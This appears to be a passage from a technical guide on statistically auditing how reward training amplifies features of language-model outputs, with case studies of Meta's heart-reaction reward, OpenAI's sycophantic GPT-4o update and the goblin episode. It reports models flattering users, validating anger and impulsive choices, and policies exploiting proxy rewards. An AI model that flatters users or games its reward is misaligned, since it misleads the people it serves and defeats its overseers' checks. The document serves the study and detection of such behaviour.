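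For text, the growth in repetition depended heavily on how the model chose words. The researchers repeatedly trained GPT-2 on a mixture of human text and its own output, and used the number of quotation marks as a rough sign of repetition. Over 13 rounds, the average number rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled words nearly in proportion to their probabilities. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the formula allowed. Beam search does not reproduce the training proportions, so the formula's assumptions probably did not hold.

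Developers often lower a model's temperature when sampling, which makes probable tokens more probable still, and this can reproduce the two-song example exactly. At a temperature of 0.5, a model choosing between two one-token answers picks each in proportion to the square of its original probability. If each new model learns perfectly from its predecessor's outputs at that temperature, an answer with a 55% share rises to 60%, then 69%, then 83%, with no reward model and no human preference for it. An auditor should therefore sample both at the settings that produced the training data and at those users encounter.

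### What the differences change in an audit

| Platform | Training pipeline | Change to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| An item with more exposure collects more clicks | A comparison shows the rater both answers | Use win rates for comparisons; if user reactions supply the reward, also record how often each feature appeared |
| Users may see how popular an item is | Raters normally do not see other votes | Confirm that the rating interface hides them |
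| Engineers retrain on new clicks, often frequently | The reward model usually stays fixed during a run | Measure after every round, and record any change to the reward model, data or reference policy |
| Equally good items can drift apart | Answers with equal reward should keep their relative shares within a run | If they drift apart, look for a closed loop, sampling settings that favour common answers, or habits spreading from other prompts |
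| Recommendations become part of users' profiles | The latest policy may become the next reference | Keep the first profile or reference as a fixed base rate, alongside the latest one |
| Logs often omit items that people saw and ignored | New comparisons can expose errors that the policy has exploited | Test the old and new reward models on the same fresh answers |
| Clicks from random recommendations slow the growth of bias | Human-written data and outputs from the original policy limit drift | Record what share of each round's data came from outside the loop |

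## Setting sample sizes, thresholds and frequency

Rare features need far more data than common ones. Suppose a feature appears in 0.72% of the reference policy's outputs, a figure from one of the production systems in the next section. An auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 1.08%, which is an amplification ratio of 1.5. The auditor first chooses two error rates. With a significance level of 5%, the test will report a change 5% of the time when there is none. With a power of 80%, it will detect a real rise of this size 80% of the time. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent outputs needed from each model is

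$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.0178}{0.0036^2} \approx 10{,}800$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for a 5% level and 80% power. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides a free software library that does this calculation.

With 10,800 outputs per model, the auditor expects to find the feature about 78 times in the reference policy's outputs and 117 times in the trained policy's. The difference between these counts typically varies by about 14 through chance (the square root of 78 + 117), and the expected gap of 39 is nearly three times that. Detecting the same 1.5-fold increase takes only about 290 outputs per model if the feature rises from 20% to 30%, but about 78,000 if it rises from 0.1% to 0.15%.

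Detecting a rise is easier than estimating its size precisely. If the auditor finds 78 and 117 cases, the ratio is 1.5, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.0.

Finding no cases may also provide little information about the true rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a safety test with 520 prompts and no harmful outputs. That result is 77% as likely at a true rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it hardly helps to distinguish the two rates. To have a 95% chance of seeing a feature at least once, an auditor needs about 300 outputs if the feature appears in 1% of them and about 3,000 if it appears in 0.1%.

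When labels cost more than outputs, the auditor can sample the outputs most likely to contain the feature more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing service, estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Items with a higher automatic risk score are more likely to be sampled, and the estimate weights each item to correct for its chance of selection. In a simulation, this narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% for the same number of labels. An auditor could use an inexpensive detector for a text feature in place of the risk score.

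### Several outputs per prompt

An auditor might try to reach 10,800 outputs by sampling ten answers to each of 1,080 prompts. But answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so each extra answer adds less information than an answer to a new prompt would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 when answers to one prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 when they always agree. With *m* answers per prompt, the variance of the estimated share grows by a factor called the design effect:

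$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If ρ, the correlation between answers to the same prompt, is 0.3, ten answers per prompt give a design effect of 3.7. The 10,800 outputs are then worth about 2,900 independent ones, and the auditor would need about 40,000 outputs, still at ten per prompt, to match 10,800 independent ones. More answers to the same 1,080 prompts would soon stop helping, because those prompts can never be worth more than 3,600 independent outputs (1,080/0.3).

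Giving both models the same prompts recovers some of the lost precision. A prompt suited to the feature tends to raise the feature's share under both models, and this common effect cancels when the auditor compares the models prompt by prompt. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of their difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing wherever practical.

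Prompts can also resemble one another, for instance when an auditor writes many from one template. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used school mathematics problems with different numbers filled into fixed templates. With 100 problems from 10 templates, 95% confidence intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

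The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples prompts instead of outputs. The auditor randomly draws, with replacement, the same number of prompts as in the original sample. Each prompt keeps all its answers from both models. The auditor then recalculates the ratio and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the ratios gives the interval. If prompts come from templates, the auditor should resample whole templates.

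Bootstrapping fails when there are too few units to resample. In Qiu's test with 10 templates, bootstrap intervals still contained the true score only 85% of the time. Estimating ρ from earlier data and multiplying the width of the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect worked better.

Rare features make the problem worse. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used a bootstrap that resampled 20 items, each with 84 outputs. For harmful answers, an ordinary test gave a *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed) of 0.025, but the bootstrap gave 0.18. Some resamples contained almost no harmful answers, which made the estimate unstable.

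### Testing hundreds of features

If an auditor tests 400 features at the 5% level and none has changed, about 20 will appear to have changed. Two common methods correct for this. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. With 400 features, the auditor can report a change only if the smallest *p*-value is below 0.05/400, or 0.000125. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of reported changes that are false. At a rate of 5%, the auditor can report 20 of the 400 features only if the twentieth-smallest *p*-value is no higher than 20/400 × 0.05, or 0.0025.

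Benjamini–Hochberg is usually better for choosing which features to investigate, because one false lead among twenty does little harm. It also needs less data. Detecting the rise from 0.72% to 1.08% takes about 20,600 outputs per model at a threshold of 0.0025, compared with about 30,100 at Holm's strictest threshold.

The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every feature the auditor tested, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine language models and corrected for all 36 possible pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant.

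Correcting *p*-values isn't enough if the auditor found the features by searching the same data. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use a language model to look for patterns in another model's behaviour. Between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. The researchers then used half of the query budget for the search and half for fresh queries to test the results, with a correction that remains valid when the tests are related. This brought the false discovery rate down to around their 10% target, but the methods also found 36% fewer true patterns on average. Some of that loss is unavoidable when the budget is fixed, though the researchers' own search method recovered part of it.

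The procedure in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) suits a comparison of reference and trained policies. It divides the prompts into two sets, keeping all answers to a prompt together. One language model reads 20 pairs of answers from the first set and describes how the two models differ. Another then tries to tell the models apart on the second set, using only that description. In a test on a model with a few edited facts, an average of 41 out of 135 descriptions passed. The others may still be correct, since the test may have missed small differences.

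Variants of one prompt should also stay in the same set. Qiu first divided the mathematics templates by difficulty level, and later found that most of the questions underlying the first set also appeared in the second in an easier or harder version.

### When the labeller makes mistakes

All of these calculations assume correct labels. If a labeller detects a fraction *r* of the outputs that have a feature and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of those that do not, a true share of *p* appears as

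$$rp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose *r* is 90% and *f* is 1%, which would be good performance for most features.

| True shares | Measured shares | True ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 18.8% to 27.7% | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| 0.72% to 1.08% | 1.64% to 1.96% | 1.5 | 1.20 |

The measured ratio for the common feature is almost right, but most of the rise in the rare one no longer appears. False positives cause this because they add about one percentage point to both measured shares. Missed cases alone would lower both shares by 10% and leave the ratio at 1.5. False positives also make the rise harder to detect, so the auditor would need about 27,000 outputs per model instead of 10,800.

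An auditor who knows the error rates can recover the true share with the Rogan–Gladen correction, (measured share − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). Dobi and colleagues suggest using it once the false positive rate, *f*, reaches about a tenth of the measured share, and in this example *f* is more than half of it. But *f* is hard to estimate precisely enough. If the labeller wrongly flags 5 of 500 outputs that people have confirmed lack the feature, the 95% interval for *f* runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The corrected base share could then be anywhere from zero to 1.5%, which makes the ratio almost meaningless.

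For rare features, it is often easier to have people check every output the labeller flags. With a sample of 10,800 outputs per model, that is only about 390 in total. Once the false positives are removed, the only remaining errors are missed cases, which do not affect the ratio if the labeller misses the same fraction for both models.

However, the labeller's error rates may differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of human-checked labels for several models assumes that the labeller behaves the same way on each. Training changes how a policy writes, so this assumption needs testing. If the true share stayed at 0.72% but the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.4%, the measured ratio would be 1.24, higher than the 1.20 measured for the real rise. Human reviewers should therefore check labels on outputs from both the reference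 policy and the trained policy.

The reported interval should include uncertainty from labelling errors as well as from sampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by drawing new values for the labeller's error rates each time it resamples the data.

Two careful labelling schemes can also define the same feature differently. Huszár and colleagues used two published ratings of media bias in their study of news on Twitter, and reported the results for both. Ranking amplified strongly partisan sources on both sides more than centrist ones under one rating, but the partisan left had relatively low amplification under the other.

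### Choosing a threshold

Recommender research and work on reward models both appear to lack an accepted threshold for excessive amplification. Huszár and colleagues reported amplification ratios and compared political parties without setting one. An auditor who needs to decide whether a system passes has three main options.

A fixed ratio, such as 1.25, is simple and applies equally to every model. But it doesn't account for quality or the ceiling on common features. In the experiments with small Qwen policies, a cut-off of 1.25 would have passed the rise in invented details, whose ratio was 1.2, and failed the rise in honest uncertainty, whose ratio was 4.9. Testing against a fixed ratio also takes a lot of data, because the auditor must show that the ratio exceeds 1.25, not just 1. If the true ratio is 1.5 and the base share is 0.72%, this takes about 54,000 outputs per model.

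The auditor can instead compare each release with earlier ones. Pinterest's system alerts staff when a weekly change is larger than the smallest change it can reliably detect, which is 5% to 6.5% of the average level in Dobi and colleagues' examples. Staff then repeat the labelling and send the most influential cases to experts before accepting the change as real. This catches sudden changes well, but it can miss slow drift. A feature that becomes 10% more common with each release will have more than doubled after eight releases, even though no single increase looks alarming. A threshold based on the smallest detectable change also becomes stricter as the sample grows, whether or not small changes matter.

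A third rule requires both amplification and a shortfall in quality. Milli and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence about political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed. For text, an auditor would call a feature a fault if the ratio's confidence interval lies above 1 and the reward model gives the feature more weight than people or a gold reward do. This rule comes closest to the definition of over-optimisation, but it takes more work and misses more real faults. Two independent tests with 80% power will both detect a real fault only 64% of the time.

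The combined rule is the best basis for calling an amplified feature a fault. Comparing with the previous release takes little work and helps the auditor decide which features to examine first. Serious faults also need absolute limits, such as a maximum rate of invented details, that apply whatever the ratios are. The auditor should write down the chosen rule before the results come in. In their pre-registered audit, Milli and colleagues found that every result significant at the 5% level stayed significant when they limited the false discovery rate to 1% across all 26 outcomes.

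### How often to check

The best direct evidence on frequency comes from checks made during training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues trained the small Qwen policy against the Qwen proxy and checked a random fraction of its answers with the gold reward. Unchecked answers received their proxy reward, while checked answers received their gold reward, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated them by more than a set tolerance. The researchers set the fine at 1 divided by the probability of a check, so it shrank as checks became more frequent.

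| Answers checked | Size of fine | Win rate against the untrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| All | None | 75.7% |

Across the three levels with fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the probability of a check (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the gain came between check probabilities of 2% and 5%. AI judges determined the win rates because the gold reward was now part of training and was no longer a neutral measure. Checking at 2% halved the capture index (the share of the proxy gain without a matching gold gain) but barely improved the judged quality.

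Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to unstable training, because a rare but very large fine lets a few answers dominate an update. More frequent checks also add more gold reward to training, which could improve the policy even without fines. When the researchers checked 5% of answers but imposed no fines, the win rate was 68.0%, so fines probably account for much of the gain at that rate of checking. They did not run this comparison at 20%.

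They also tried targeted checks, which examined answers that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than the Llama proxy did. The threshold would have selected 5% of the original policy's answers, but the rate rose to 8.2% during training as the two proxies disagreed more often. Targeted checks reached a win rate of 73.1%, compared with 70.9% for random checks at 5%, but the difference was within the margin of error. The gain per thousand checks was about the same, at 0.26 points for targeted checks and 0.28 for random ones. Random checks are easier to budget for, and the policy may learn to exploit a predictable rule.

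This experiment used one small policy and one small proxy, with two or three training runs per condition. It supports frequent, mild checks during training, but it did not test how often to repeat an exposure audit. The right interval depends more on how often the model changes and what labels cost. At Pinterest, replacing human reviewers with a language model made it possible to measure daily instead of monthly or quarterly. An auditor of a deployed model could label about 1,540 outputs a day to reach 10,800 in a week, provided the mix of prompts stays similar from week to week.

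### What to demand of an audit report

A reader of someone else's audit should expect to find:

- the base rate behind each ratio, with the prompts and sampling settings for both models
- the number of prompts as well as the number of outputs, and intervals that allow for related prompts
- the smallest change the audit could reliably have detected
- the number of features tested, including unreported ones, and the correction applied
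- confirmation on held-out prompts for any feature that came from an exploratory search
- the labeller's false positive rate on each model's outputs, as checked by people
- the threshold, and evidence that the auditor set it before seeing the results
- a separate measure of quality for every feature the report calls a fault
- results for serious faults chosen in advance, even where the ratio is close to 1

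## Applying the audit to two production systems

Meta and OpenAI have each described a chatbot model that went wrong because it was trained on users' reactions. Meta's researchers published enough figures to calculate amplification ratios. OpenAI published none for its faulty update, but its account of the release shows what an exposure audit would have needed to catch the problem.

### Meta's reward for heart reactions

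Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of messages, often at the end of a friendly conversation. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

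The training set had a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's reply and a label showing whether the reply received a heart. The researchers raised the share of hearted replies to 10%, because a random sample would have contained very few. As in a recommender's log, a missing heart did not necessarily mean the user disliked the reply. On later conversations, the reward model scored a hearted reply higher than an unhearted one about 85% of the time.

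The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, using repeated best-of-4 selection and a KL penalty. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, and differed only in the weight on the heart reward. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

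| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average score from the heart reward model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per million messages in the live test | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% for the moderate version (95% interval 0.7% to 19%) and by 28% for the aggressive one (19% to 37%). The larger rise is clearly statistically significant. The smaller one is borderline, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many. A design effect of only 1.2 would make the smaller rise statistically insignificant.

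Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%. A reward model assigned these scores on a fixed set of prompts, not in the live test. The percentages mean little because only differences between such scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 means that a judge would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. Some of the fall may have occurred because a larger heart weight left less training effort for helpfulness, rather than because pursuing hearts did harm.

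Whether this counts as over-optimisation depends on the choice of gold reward. The heart reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33%, and real hearts rose too, so an auditor who used hearts as the gold reward would find no over-optimisation. If helpfulness is the gold reward, quality was already slightly lower at the smaller weight.

### Counting farewells

The aggressive version tended to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, it replied with a farewell and did so again on each of the following turns. Relative to the baseline, the amplification ratio for messages containing "bye" is 2.8 (2.0/0.72) for the moderate version and 3.9 (2.8/0.72) for the aggressive one. About 1,300 independent messages from each model would give an auditor an 80% chance of detecting the smaller rise.

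The share of "bye" among hearted messages is a stricter base rate, because it accounts for users' apparent liking for farewells. Han and colleagues don't report that share, but they found that messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. If "bye" was as common in that data as in the baseline's messages, it appeared in about 1.4% of hearted messages (2 × 0.72%). Both versions still exceeded that rate, with ratios of 1.4 and 1.9.

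This calculation assumes that "bye" was as common in the training data as in the baseline's messages. The training data came from models that Meta had deployed earlier, which may have used "bye" more often. The moderate version's excess would disappear if "bye" appeared in 1.0% of the training messages, and the aggressive version's would disappear at 1.4%. The result also depends on which average the researchers used. If they compared "bye" messages with the average in the training set, where they had raised the share of hearts to 10%, the share of "bye" among hearted messages would be about 1.6%, which both versions would still exceed.

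Farewells probably explain little of the rise in hearts. If the additional farewells attracted hearts at the same doubled rate, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would raise total hearts by only about 2%, compared with the 28% observed. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as the more cheerful tone the researchers noticed, so an auditor who removed only the farewells would have left most of the change in place.

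Timing could explain the doubled rate, even if users don't like being told goodbye. People tend to give hearts as they are leaving, which is also when a chatbot has reason to say goodbye. To test this, the auditor could compare people's ratings of replies with and without a farewell in conversations where the user was not leaving. The heart reward model failed an informal version of this test. It gave a high score to a reply that answered a user's greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing them a wonderful day.

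It would also help to count farewells per conversation. Suppose one conversation in ten ends with a single "bye". If conversations last ten messages, "bye" appears in 1% of messages, but if they last five, it appears in 2%. A chatbot that only halved the length of its conversations would have a ratio of 2 when farewells are counted per message and 1 when they are counted per conversation. Han and colleagues did not publish the figures needed to check this, although the repeated goodbyes show that shorter conversations cannot be the whole explanation.

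They judged the moderate version acceptable because they saw no repetitive farewells in its answers. A rule that failed any feature with a ratio above 1.25 would have rejected it. Neither verdict is obviously right, because 2% is still a small share and many of those farewells may have been appropriate. The rate of farewells in the middle of conversations would be a better test than the overall share.

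### What a prepared list would have missed

An auditor with a standard list of features would have checked length first and found almost no change. Average length rose by 1% in the moderate version and fell by 2% in the aggressive one. A sentiment classifier would have detected the more positive tone, as the researchers' classifier did.

Replies from both heart-trained versions also contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's. A list of features could easily include these questions, but an auditor looking only for features that became more common would miss the change. The change also looks smaller when measured by replies without a question. If follow-up questions fell from 40% of replies to 20%, the ratio would be 0.5 for replies with a question but only 1.3 for replies without one.

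Only the farewell finding depended on a feature that nobody would have thought to list. The researchers found it by reading the trained models' answers. Comparing word frequencies in the hearted and unhearted training messages could have raised suspicion earlier. In 100,000 hearted messages, a 1.4% share would mean about 1,400 containing "bye", compared with about 720 expected by chance. But the comparison would also have flagged many other words, including words of thanks and affection, so the auditor would still have had to check which ones the reward model scored too highly.

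Han and colleagues found another weakness: the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. They concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. The amplification ratio for false answers may therefore stay near 1, as it did for following users' wrong suggestions in the Qwen and Llama experiments. Exposure counts could not have revealed this weakness, so an auditor would have to test factual accuracy separately.

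### OpenAI's update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that made it far too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

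According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. This early assessment included no measurements, so it doesn't establish how much the new reward contributed.

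The update did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, add details from employees. In user tests of several candidate models, people preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH used over-the-top language to validate users and did too much to prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be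 true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but either way some staff had identified the problem as sycophancy before release.

HH tended to prolong conversations, whereas Meta's heart reward produced the opposite tendency. A list of features based on one of these incidents would have been a poor guide to the other.

### What an exposure audit would have needed

The auditor would first have had to turn sycophancy into features that a labeller could recognise. Praise for the user is fairly easy to label, but encouragement of an impulsive decision is harder because the labeller has to judge whether it was reasonable. The prompts would also have had to give the model a chance to flatter, for instance by presenting a weak business plan. Suppose the share of flattering responses doubled from 20% to 40% on such prompts but stayed at 5% on all others. If those prompts made up a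 tenth of the sample, the overall share would rise only from 6.5% to 8.5%, a ratio of 1.3.

The base rate was a more serious problem. The rollback restored GG, a version from late March, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. Suppose, with invented figures, that unearned praise appeared in 5% of answers before March, 15% under GG and 30% under HH. The ratio for HH would be 2 against GG and 6 against the earlier model. Comparing the restored model with HH would make the rollback look like a complete success, although unearned praise would still be three times as common as before March. An auditor therefore needed saved answers from a model older than GG.

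An auditor would have had enough data, since detecting a rise from 15% to 30% takes only about 120 independent answers from each version. But testing each change separately might have hidden the problem. Suppose flattering answers scored 0.2 points lower than other answers under the original reward, and two proposed changes each raised their relative score by 0.15. Either change alone would leave flattering answers 0.05 points behind, but both together would put them 0.1 points ahead. The auditor would therefore have had to score answers with the combined reward that OpenAI planned to use.

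Even a clear rise in flattery might not have stopped the release, because the combined rule counts a feature as a fault only if quality also falls short. People in the user tests preferred HH, so an auditor who measured quality by their votes would have concluded that users valued the new style and allowed the release. The audit needed a standard that did not depend on immediate approval, such as expert ratings based on OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

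A count of single answers would probably have missed some of the most serious behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who used ChatGPT for many hours a day and came to believe, for example, that they lived in a simulated reality. Testing whether a model encourages such beliefs requires long conversations, because each reply may be only slightly more agreeable than the last.

Outsiders could not have calculated a ratio from OpenAI's account, because the company did not publish the share of answers that were sycophantic for HH, GG or any earlier version. They would have had to collect HH's answers themselves during the few days it was available.

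### OpenAI's use of feedback since the rollback

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over behaviour problems, even when user tests looked good. By August 2025, according to *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it had changed how it used feedback, though it did not say how. It still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a useful product. HH had also done well on that measure, so return visits are not an independent check on sycophancy.

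Thumbs ratings were only one source of user preferences. An excerpt from the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* describes training GPT-4o on head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Head-to-head comparisons cannot correct for users who prefer the more flattering of two answers.

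OpenAI has since published some relative figures. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported that sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5, a ratio of about 0.4. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers, or ratios of 0.31 and 0.25. These figures suggest a large improvement, but they do not identify which of GPT-4o's several versions supplied the base rate. If that version was unusually sycophantic, the improvement over earlier models would be smaller.

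Many users disliked the change. OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question", and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a post quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. An auditor who counted any praise for the user would probably have recorded an increase. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI distinguished these phrases from flattery. An auditor would need to see OpenAI's labelling rules to judge whether that distinction was sound.

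Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (Fortune, 2026), but some of them protested strongly. Ratings from that group would be a poor measure of quality for everyone else, because they had stayed with GPT-4o when most people had moved on.

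Anthropic reported that its own model showed sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. These figures show where the behaviour is common, but without a base rate they don't show whether training amplified it.

### Meta's checks on its character chatbots

Meta has described a more cautious use of reactions in another product, the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report on 15 versions of the underlying model. They trained models to predict user signals, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether the person continued the conversation, and concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning.

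Two of their reasons closely match the heart experiment. People usually gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries were common, so the model learned to favour pleasantries. People also tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the model learned to prefer long answers over asking questions. The same pattern might explain why Meta's heart-trained chatbots asked fewer follow-up questions.

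The team still used predicted thumbs-up and continuation to help select answers for supervised training. This best-of-n selection limits the optimisation pressure on those signals but does not remove it. The work overlapped in time with the heart experiment and concerned a different product, so it is not evidence that Meta has abandoned heart rewards elsewhere.

Nie and colleagues also monitor features much as an exposure audit would. They compare how often features such as emojis appear in preferred and rejected answers, then track the same features after each stage of training. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. Version 11 was among the most successful, raising engagement per active user by 18%, while version 12 lowered it by 2.9%. The team therefore could not have told from the rise in emojis alone which version had gone wrong.

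A disagreement between reward models gave a clearer warning. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. The team now aims to keep the win rate on user conversations below 65%. It based that limit largely on one failure, and it judged success by engagement, which the training was also meant to increase.

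One of their experiments is a reason not to blame the reward model for every amplified feature. They removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, yet the average number per answer still rose 2.4-fold over 120 training steps, from 0.2 to 0.48. The researchers attribute this to the model copying emojis from earlier turns in the conversation. Alternatively, the reward model may have favoured a cheerful style that tends to come with emojis.

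### OpenAI's search for goblins

OpenAI carried out something close to an exposure audit when its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, to 2.75 times its earlier level, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as under other settings.

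Part of this difference could have come from the personality's instructions, which asked for playful language. OpenAI therefore compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher. This reward was not based on users' reactions, but an auditor would use the same check for a heart or thumbs-up reward.

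Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers generated without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only with them. A count limited to Nerdy users would have missed this spread. The team had included the words in its first check only because a safety researcher had happened to notice a few of them. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its mentions rose again.
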